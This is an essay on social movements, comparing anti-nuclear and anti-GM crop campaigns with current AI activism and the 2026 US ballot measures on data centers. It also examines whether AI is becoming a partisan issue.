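In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested the idea on 18 wealthy democracies in the period before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. For each country, Kolb calculated the share of planned reactors that companies never built or had to abandon. This is a better measure of a movement's effect than the size of the nuclear industry. Nuclear power supplied 37 percent of Switzerland's electricity and 12 percent of Canada's, yet Swiss campaigners had stopped a much larger share of planned reactors.

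Anti-nuclear movements did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opposition formed before the country had any nuclear power stations. None of the four built one. Disagreement among politicians was also strongly associated with success, but the strength of a movement did not by itself predict it. Open institutions mattered only in the other 14 countries, probably because governments that had already spent heavily on reactors would not change policy willingly, so opponents needed ways to obstruct them.

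Kolb describes West Germany's political system as open, while Kitschelt describes it as closed. They differ mainly over labels, since Kolb treats federalism and strong courts as signs of openness, while Kitschelt treats decentralization and independent courts as limits on the state's capacity. Both conclude that these features helped opponents of nuclear power. They disagree more seriously about Sweden, where Kolb finds only limited success before 1986.

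One weakness of Kolb's measure is that it also counts reactors that companies canceled because demand for electricity had slowed. But his case studies show politicians responding to opposition. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how unpopular nuclear power was and said the country would introduce it only with broad public support. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended a festival against a planned reactor at Carnsore Point in 1978. Two years later the main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power, and the government postponed the project the same month and never revived it.

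### Austria's narrow referendum

Austria completed its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf near Vienna, in 1978. The governing Social Democrats expected to win a referendum on whether to start it, but on November 5 voters rejected the plant by 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent, a difference of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the reactor never produced electricity.

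The movement had put the issue on the agenda, but it also needed luck. Kolb describes Austrian protest as only moderately strong and public opinion as fairly unfavorable to it. The conservative opposition took no official side, but most of its leaders argued for a "no" vote. Kolb thinks the plant would very probably have opened if they hadn't. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors.

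### Germany's path to closure

The West German movement began with local disputes. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village near the French border. Police removed them, but several thousand people retook the site within days, and the occupation lasted most of the year. A court suspended construction because it doubted that a delay would cause a power shortage. The reactor was never built.

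At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, the authorities issued a building permit soon after the 1976 national election. They announced it only after the company had moved equipment in overnight and police had blocked access to the site. Two weeks later 10,000 people came to protest, and some fought the police. Newspapers and national politicians could no longer treat nuclear power as a local matter.

Violence harmed the French movement much more than the West German one. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people protested at Malville, the site of an experimental reactor, and the demonstration turned into a battle with police. The French movement never fully recovered. Kolb attributes the difference partly to political parties. State branches of both West German governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, were turning against nuclear power, while French parties argued mainly about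 who should own the industry.

The grounds for challenging nuclear plants in court also differed between countries. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* reports considerable anti-nuclear litigation in the United States, West Germany and France. French opponents could usually challenge only procedural irregularities, but West German judges had reason to examine safety itself because a 1976 law required every precaution that current science and technology made possible. In 1977 West German courts halted work at Brokdorf and three other sites, and the Brokdorf judges noted that politicians no longer agreed on what the public interest was. The West German government also made new reactors conditional on a workable plan for their waste. The authorities issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982.

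Activists from West Germany's anti-nuclear campaigns helped found the Green Party in 1980. It threatened to take votes from the Social Democrats, who after Chernobyl called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The two parties formed a national government in 1998, and their 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could still produce.

Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right government weakened this law in 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Large protests followed in Germany, and two weeks after the accident the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. Merkel suspended the extension, and parliament voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The energy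 crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures only until April 15, 2023.

### Accidents and costs

Without Fukushima, Merkel would probably have kept the extension. But the accident had little effect in countries where the anti-nuclear movement was weaker. *Atomkraft Nein Danke* notes that Britain, France and the United States did little beyond reviewing safety.

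Chernobyl allows a closer comparison because its radiation reached several countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact*, Koopmans and Duyvendak used newspaper reports to count protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protest surged in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant less than a month before the accident. Participation rose less in Switzerland and hardly at all in France. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, officials told children not to play on the grass, while French officials across the river said that lettuces similar to Kehl's were harmless.

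After the Chernobyl accident, the Dutch government quickly postponed a decision on new reactors because an election was close. The few rallies that followed drew only dozens of people. Politicians may respond to an accident because they expect public anger, even if no one has organized protests yet.

Cost is a more serious rival explanation, especially in the United States. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive.

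Protest was also one reason the projects were slow. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity in West Germany would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, instead of 14.7, without court delays and changes in safety rules. The difference probably overstates the movement's effect, because regulators had their own reasons to tighten the rules. But it suggests that campaigners could make reactors less profitable even when they lost in court. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of public opinion, protest and Green parties, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy.

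### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Environmental groups had criticized genetic engineering since the 1980s without attracting much public interest. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Later that year the first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary beans. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers connected these stories, and between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

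Activists opposed to genetically modified (GM) crops blocked ships, destroyed test fields and handed out leaflets at supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most large European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The chains gave up little by doing so, since the first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

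EU rules gave national governments two ways to restrict genetically modified (GM) crops. Governments voted together on whether to approve new crops, and a country could temporarily ban an approved crop at home if it cited a risk to health or the environment. Austria and Luxembourg did this with GM maize in 1997. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing, and together they had enough votes to do so. The French and Italian environment ministers belonged to Green parties, which had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement and now helped the campaign against GM crops.

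The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, when approvals resumed after the new rules took effect. This was a de facto moratorium, because no law had ordered officials to stop. In 2006, after the moratorium had ended, the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade rules.

### What did protest contribute?

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) examined these and other cases for lessons about AI. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the European GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear exit between 2011 and 2023 by 10 to 30 points. These figures are rough personal judgments, based on two to four hours of research for most cases and a deeper study of GM crops. Harrison has also taken part in AI protests.

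The German estimate seems reasonable for the protests after Fukushima but low for the movement as a whole, since the Green Party and the 2002 law both came out of earlier campaigns. The GM estimate is plausible. Mad cow disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators, but it was unrelated to genetic engineering, so someone had to persuade people to connect the two. The effect of the field destruction is harder to assess. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but companies also had less reason to test crops they could not get approved.

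Harrison emphasizes trigger events, which are widely publicized events that draw people into a movement. They need not demonstrate the danger that activists warn about. Dolly the cloned sheep harmed no one, and GM crops had no disaster comparable to Fukushima. However, trigger events are much easier to identify afterward than to predict, since many food scares and scientific announcements have started no movement.

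Harrison also thinks the GM campaign succeeded because activists talked about injustice more than probabilities. They blamed particular companies, especially the American seed company Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". They also attracted farmers, consumer groups and religious organizations that had different objections to the crops.

Opponents of a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet used similar methods. The researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and journalists presented the dispute as one between an Indigenous community and a rich university backed by Bill Gates. Harvard's advisers halted the test about a month later. Like the risks of advanced AI, the experiment's risks lay in the future and were hard to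 explain. But a university can abandon an experiment far more easily than a company can abandon its main product.

### Have the restrictions lasted?

Many governments are now undoing or reconsidering nuclear restrictions. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 law to phase out nuclear power, and Denmark announced a study of small reactors, forty years after its parliament had ruled out nuclear power. Switzerland's government proposed allowing new reactors, which voters had banned in 2017. Italy's government sent parliament a bill to allow nuclear power again, although voters had rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011. In January 2026 the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another plant in Japan, the company's first restart since the accident.

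Much of this revival comes from worries about climate change and imported gas, and from AI companies' demand for electricity. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is preparing to restart.

So far the European revival consists mostly of new laws, plans and longer operating lives for old reactors. Austria still prohibits nuclear power. Closures have proved harder to reverse than bans, because replacing a power station takes many years and billions of euros. Germany has not reopened any reactors, and demolition crews blew up the cooling towers of one former plant in October 2025.

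The GM restrictions have lasted longer but have always been incomplete. The movement kept GM crops out of most European fields. European farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, on less than 100,000 hectares, while US farmers grow GM crops on more than 70 million. But GM crops are still part of Europe's food supply, because it imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA, while most older GM crops contain genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. On April 21, 2026, the Council of the EU adopted new rules that will relax controls on many of these plants (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026).

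The EU's new law on gene-edited plants creates two categories. The first covers plants whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, as Lithuania's Ministry of Environment explains in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026). Regulators will treat these plants much like ordinary crops. Plants in the second category will face stricter controls, and the law also bars gene-edited plants from organic farming, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Herbicide tolerance, the trait behind much of the original dispute, remains under tighter control because plants edited for it cannot enter the first category.

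The European Parliament gave final approval to the regulation on new genomic techniques on June 17, 2026. Opponents did not have enough votes to change or reject the text, according to Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation*. They faced the same high threshold as opponents of the message-scanning rules three weeks later. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* says that publication will start a two-year implementation period, so farmers cannot use the new rules before mid-2028. Crops with genes from other species remain under the old rules.

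### Is AI more like a reactor or a railroad?

Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, argues that societies almost never contain technologies with as many uses as electricity or the printing press. Harrison replies that what matters is who is developing a technology and why. A few large companies, supported by governments that want to stay competitive, are building the most advanced AI. Reactors and GM seeds came from similar alliances, and opponents sometimes beat them.

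The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. Countries that rejected reactors could burn coal or gas, build wind farms or import electricity, and farmers who rejected GM seeds could plant ordinary ones. Harrison accepts that advanced AI models have no obvious substitute. If a ban covered only the training of more powerful models, people could keep using existing ones, so the public would lose less than under a ban on AI. Companies would still lose the profits they expected from the next models.

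Protesters also had visible targets: they could occupy the reactor site at Wyhl, pull up crops in a test plot or stand outside a supermarket. AI's data centers are just as visible, but neighbors who stop one may only move it to another town. Blocking a data center also restricts AI in general, including uses that few people oppose.

Rivalry between countries is another difference between nuclear power and AI. Germany could close its nuclear power stations without giving another country a military advantage, while American and Chinese leaders fear falling behind in AI. Harrison notes that Sweden abandoned a nuclear weapons program in the 1960s, but credits protest with only a small part of that decision. Swedish leaders also doubted that a few bombs would protect the country and wanted to spend the money on other things. A government that expects AI to decide future wars would be harder to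 persuade to restrict it.

The AI industry can also spend more. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison thought in 2023 that lobbying on AI was probably smaller. That may no longer be true, given the money behind the super PAC network Leading the Future. GM companies failed in Europe despite their money, but they were selling a product shoppers hardly wanted.

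AI has already spread much further into daily life. Harrison put the number of users in 2023 at hundreds of millions, and there are now more than a billion. Kolb's results suggest that campaigners do best before a country has invested in a technology. That time has passed for AI in general, but perhaps not for systems that companies have yet to build. Michael Dello, one of Harrison's readers, adds that people used nuclear weapons, GM crops and fossil fuels before deciding to restrict them. If an AI system were dangerous enough, there might be no time to learn from using it.

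Another reader, Mikhail Samin, thinks AI is "more like railroads", because politicians consider it essential to their country's competitiveness and companies might spend tens of billions of dollars to protect it. Samin would like politicians to see AI as they came to see CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but says this would require a clear scientific consensus about the danger. Samin also worries that loud protests would lead politicians to placate the public without addressing the technical problem. Harrison answers that the German nuclear industry also had enormous sums at stake, since the 2010 extension was expected to bring it €73 billion in extra profits. Harrison adds that public campaigns helped to restrict CFCs.

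Samin is probably right that AI's economic and military importance makes it harder to stop than a GM crop. But the history of railroads is less discouraging for campaigners than Samin implies. American farmers in the Grange movement objected to what the railroads charged. They could not have stopped the railroads and mostly did not want to, because they needed them to reach their markets. In the 1870s several Midwestern states passed laws to limit rates, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads nationally.

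## Whether AI can sustain a single-issue cause

The Grange's members paid freight charges every season, which gave them a reason to stay organized. Groups that campaign against AI itself do not yet have a constituency like that. PauseAI's largest protest, in February 2026, drew about 300 people. On November 3, some 260,000 Americans voted on local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and 73 percent favored restriction. AI's future as a political cause depends largely on how much those voters share the protesters' concerns.

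### The protest groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a global pause through lobbying, letters to legislators and marches. Stop AI, a much smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco theater to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for their trial.

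Britain's Pull the Plug began in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that climate and economic campaigners have often made the same demand, with little success.

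Pull the Plug and PauseAI organized the London march. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind near King's Cross station, then met in small groups to discuss their fears about AI. The crowd peaked at an estimated 300 people, and Pull the Plug put the total for the day at 500. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen. That is fast growth, but from such a low base that it is weak evidence of how large the movement could become.

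The marchers had very different reasons for coming. Many mentioned data centers and their water use. A children's book illustrator carried a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a musician suggested licensing AI for approved purposes only. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence worried about human extinction. A speaker who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its App Store prices hardly mentioned AI at all. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with these different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down.

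The march evidently drew people who do not follow the AI industry. The marchers Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, though it had dominated the week's AI news. Organizers need such recruits if they want a mass movement, but this kind of recruit worries Leicht.

### A party that likes technology

The most successful new party with a technological identity supports AI. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo and founded Team Mirai ("future") in May 2025. That July it won one seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, with about 2.6 percent of the proportional vote. In the lower-house election of February 2026 it won about 6.7 percent and 11 of the 465 seats, a better result than the German Pirates ever had in a national election.

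Team Mirai presents AI mainly as a way to govern better. It has used a chatbot to answer voters' questions about its program, and builds software that helps people follow bills and political spending. But in 2026, when nearly every other party promised to cut the consumption tax, Team Mirai opposed a cut and wanted to lower social insurance premiums instead. Some of its voters may have cared more about this position than about software.

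The Japanese party's success is weak evidence that enthusiasm for AI wins votes because, like the Czech Pirates in their 2017 breakthrough, it was known for technology but did well by talking about other issues. Japan's electoral system also helped, since all 11 of the party's seats came from proportional lists. An American party with the same share of the vote, spread evenly across the country, would win no seats in Congress.

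### Forty wins in 41 contests

Local opponents of data centers have won far more than the protest groups have, and without a party. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 66 percent to 34 to require voter approval before the city creates large tax-incentive districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers. *Governing* reports that the ban had no formal opposition because the proposed facility's developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign.

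On November 3, voters decided 41 ballot measures on data center development, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring extra review of large industrial projects.

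Ohio had 21 data center measures, more than any other state. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Piqua and three other places banned all data centers. Wilmington's city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a data center. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but residents still overturned all four rezonings with about 80 percent of the vote.

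*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) uses a broader count of 47 measures and also finds only one defeat for the restrictive side. The results varied with what each measure proposed.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
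| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Voters were much more willing to reject a building than to approve a procedure. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where a developer wanted to put a data center at an old power plant, residents could influence the project only by adopting zoning, yet just 53 percent voted to do so. This is a poor sign for Pull the Plug, whose main demand is a procedure, a citizens' assembly on AI. However, people would more easily see what the assembly has to do with AI than what a zoning rule has to do with a data center.

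The 41 contests are not a random sample of American towns. Most measures reach a ballot because a project is nearby and opponents have organized, so the results probably overstate opposition in an average town. They do not overstate it greatly, though, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large national majorities against building a data center in the voter's own community. Lundry puts opposition at 76 percent in both the CBS and NBC exit polls.

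The wins also differ in what they achieved. Advisory votes are not binding, and Wilmington's vote stopped a project that was already in trouble. The bans are firmer. Amy Wong, whose group supported the Monterey Park measure, pointed out that developers can no longer overturn the ban by paying to elect a friendlier city council. But a company that can't build in Monterey Park can still look for another town.

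### Are the voters objecting to AI?

Higher electricity bills are the most common worry about data centers, named by 23 percent of the 1,952 registered voters whom the polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed in October. Another 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent named strain on the power grid and 13 percent named water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in showing that people object to something other than AI. But the results fit the reasons that local campaigners give. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* lists electricity prices, water, noise and air pollution as the concerns behind petitions in several cities, and residents of Monterey Park made similar complaints.

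How opposition varies with location is better evidence, because it does not depend on people's stated reasons. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centers in the country as a whole, with 40 percent on each side, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Someone who fears that AI will cause mass unemployment or human extinction has no reason to object more to a nearby data center than to a distant one. The 25-point difference between local and national opposition must come mostly from effects on the neighborhood.

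The same group can also support AI and oppose its data centers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of President Trump's "MAGA" supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

The laws regulate land and electricity use, and none of them limits what a company may do with an AI model. A ban on facilities above 25 megawatts applies to data centers that store films or process payments as well as those that train AI, and it still allows small AI data centers to open.

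Still, AI contributes to the opposition. Data centers existed for decades without causing opposition like this. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that a September 2026 AP-NORC poll found Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centers, but he warns against dismissing their complaints about bills and water as irrational.

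Focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, suggest how the two are connected. Participants called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some suspected that companies would use them for surveillance. When Buchanan told them that data centers support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, they replied that those services already worked well, so they saw no need for more buildings. European shoppers were similarly indifferent to the first GM crops.

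Some of the anger is about control. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the facilities. Pennsylvania Democrat Paige Cognetti appealed to this feeling with a complaint that could apply equally to a coal mine. Her congressional campaign ad compared data centers with the big companies of the state's past, which had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

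This evidence suggests that the November votes were mainly about the buildings. AI led to more and larger buildings and made them easier to dislike, but AI itself was the main worry for perhaps one voter in six. That minority is still far larger than the membership of any AI protest group.

### How 56 percent and 1 percent can both be true

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" issue in their choice of a candidate for Congress. A week later, Buchanan said of Cygnal's post-election poll that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Commentators used the first number to argue that this had been a data center election and the second to argue that it had not.

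The polls measured different things. NBC asked voters to rate how much the issue mattered, and they could give any number of issues the same rating. Buchanan's description implies that Cygnal's respondents chose from a list of reasons, so AI competed with the others on the list. NBC's item also included data centers, while Buchanan mentioned only AI, and that narrower scope may have lowered Cygnal's figure a little.

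Suppose 100 voters answer both kinds of question. The 23 "crucial" and 33 "major" ratings for AI match NBC's results, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Voters | Cost of living | Corruption | AI and data centers | What drove their vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Crucial | Major | Major | Cost of living |
| 22 | Crucial | Crucial | Crucial | Corruption |
| 1 | Major | Minor | Crucial | AI and data centers |
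| 44 | Crucial | Major | Minor | Cost of living |

Of the 56 people in the first three groups, all of whom call AI and data centers crucial or major, only one names them as the reason for voting. The two answers are consistent because other issues matter more to the remaining 55. NBC's full results fit this explanation, because 90 percent of voters gave a high rating to corruption, 89 percent to the cost of living, 74 percent to the war in Iran and 73 percent to immigration enforcement.

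The 56 percent probably also overstates how many people took the issue into account. TrueDot tested this by randomly dividing its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Lundry concludes that many people will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes it did, but not if they can easily say it didn't.

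Other polls fit this reasoning. About a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centers "crucial", close to NBC's 23 percent. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3 percent named data centers, ranking them 14th of 15. An October NBC poll that asked about the most important issue facing the country also got 3 percent. Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centers, argues that even 3 percent is a large change, since hardly anyone would have given that answer in 2024.

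Data centers probably decided the votes of 1 to 3 percent of people and influenced the votes of perhaps a quarter to a third. The first group could matter in a close race but is too small to support a party. The second group would abandon the issue if a more urgent one gave them reason to vote the other way.

The ballot measures are consistent with this. A local measure covers only data centers, so a voter who considers them the 14th most important issue can oppose them without giving up anything on the 13 that matter more. In a vote for Congress, the same person has to accept a candidate's whole program. Local referendums therefore suit a cause that many people support but few prioritize, though most countries and many American states offer few of them.

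### Did the issue elect anyone?

Several candidates who opposed data centers did well. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took tough positions on data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) attributes the party's victory partly to the issue.

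But 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so their candidates might have won anyway. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, but most of them may have already preferred Democrats. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed local data centers and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, as one would expect if the issue was not very important to them.

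Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. This is weak evidence as well, because campaigns may save unusual messages for difficult races. Reason suggests another explanation, that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noticed that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Established politicians were taking up the issue before anyone had built an organization around it.

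### What a shared target can and cannot do

A data center gives people with different fears a single thing to oppose. A retired couple worried about their electricity bill, a programmer worried about losing work and a PauseAI member worried about extinction can all vote no on the same rezoning. At Wyhl, farmers and students opposed the same reactor for different reasons, and their alliance lasted long enough to stop it.

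The alliance is likely to weaken once someone offers a remedy. If a developer agrees to pay for its own power plant, that may satisfy the couple. Better cooling and a site farther from houses would address much of the concern about water and noise. None of these changes would save the programmer's job, and the PauseAI member would gain nothing because the company would still train the same model. A developer can therefore divide its opponents by offering concessions to the largest group, which is also the cheapest to satisfy.

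Workers' fears could provide a stronger bond because they concern the technology itself, not where anyone builds, but a movement cannot campaign for long on fear without a demand. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they worried that AI would end careers they were just beginning. When asked how policymakers should respond, Mamo admitted that there was no strong set of answers yet. The best he could suggest was training programs and rules on AI-related layoffs, and he doubted that the government could tell when automation had caused a layoff.

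The London slogan, "Slow down", is vague enough for nearly everyone to accept, but it hides disagreements. The musician who wanted to license approved uses of AI and the graduate who feared extinction would want very different laws, and the musician might be content with a powerful model as long as it did not write songs. Lurken argues that campaigners do not have to choose between present and future harms. That is true of a march, where people can carry different signs, but anyone drafting a bill has to specify what it prohibits.

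The anti-nuclear movement also had members with different concerns, but one law could satisfy most of them. Closing the reactors ended the risk of an accident, the production of more waste and the local disputes. A global halt to new AI models might satisfy people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction, but existing data centers would keep running, which would not help people worried about their electricity bills. No current demand satisfies all three groups.

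### Has the capture Leicht predicted occurred?

Leicht predicted that a popular AI safety movement would drift toward its recruits' other grievances, and that politicians would then satisfy it with laws that did little about catastrophic risk. The drift has not clearly happened. PauseAI still has the same demand, and the campaigns against data centers don't show that the safety movement drifted, because they began outside it. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces them partly to Black environmental organizers who had been fighting the facilities for years.

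Public unease about AI has had its greatest political effect through votes on zoning, power and water. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers, but her promise did not cover how companies train or test their models. Cygnal's respondents included AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Leicht thought politicians would find it easy to satisfy this kind of general demand with the wrong law.

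Environmental groups have the strongest claim to the issue so far. Climate Power, an advocacy group, published a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in that conclusion. But if Democratic candidates believe it, they will treat data centers as an energy issue, and campaigners who want to prevent human extinction will have to persuade them that the issue is not only about energy.

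AI safety groups could still benefit. A fight over a data center leaves a town with experienced organizers, a list of supporters and a distrust of technology companies, all of which PauseAI lacks in most places. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wants to take this opportunity to demand a federal agency that would evaluate AI systems before release. But even some people who worked for winning candidates would resist a broader halt. Mamo opposes a national ban on building data centers because parts of the country want the investment.

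## Whether AI is dividing along party lines

Most Republican voters don't want a data center in their community, but Republicans in Congress, on average, lean toward building more of them. So far AI has divided politicians more than it has divided voters. Voters could still split along party lines, because they often adopt the positions of politicians they already support.

### How a dispute among politicians reaches voters

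*Issue Evolution* (1989), by the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson, describes this process in the case of race and the American parties. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress were, if anything, slightly more favorable to civil rights than Democrats. Liberal northern Democrats won many seats in 1958, and the Republican presidential nominee in 1964 was Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Activists noticed the parties' records moving apart before ordinary voters did. Once voters saw a clear difference, some changed parties and others changed their views.

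Carmines and Stimson thought most issues fade before they can divide voters. An issue that does so has to stay in politics for years and be "easy", meaning that people can react to it without technical knowledge. Rules for testing AI models are a hard issue, while a proposed data center at the edge of town is an easy one.

Voters can also influence party leaders. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), Eric Schickler showed that many northern Democratic voters and state parties supported civil rights by the 1940s, well before the party's national leaders did. The fight over data centers also began with residents, and candidates joined it later.

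### What happened with climate change

Climate change was not always a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to act on the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate approved without opposition. Environmentalists disliked the Senate's 1997 vote against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from cutting emissions, but that vote was also bipartisan, at 95 to 0.

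Congress became more divided over climate change after the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, the largest climate law in American history.

Voters divided over climate change in a similar way. In Gallup's polling, about half of each party's supporters said in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58 percent in 2013 to 78 percent in 2023, while the share of Republicans stayed at just under a quarter.

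Republican voters seem to have come to doubt climate science mainly in reaction to Democratic politicians. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula reached this conclusion by comparing decades of news coverage with polls. Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican skeptics did. The more common explanation is that Republican politicians and their allies in industry taught Republican voters to doubt the science. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats could make AI partisan just by campaigning on it prominently, even if few Republicans defended the industry.

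### Where members of Congress stand

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard is the broadest attempt to measure the division in Congress. It covers 537 members and draws on their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. Each member receives scores from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster).

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that a member's party predicted the member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. On national security, which includes competition with China, the averages were 4.4 and 3.9.

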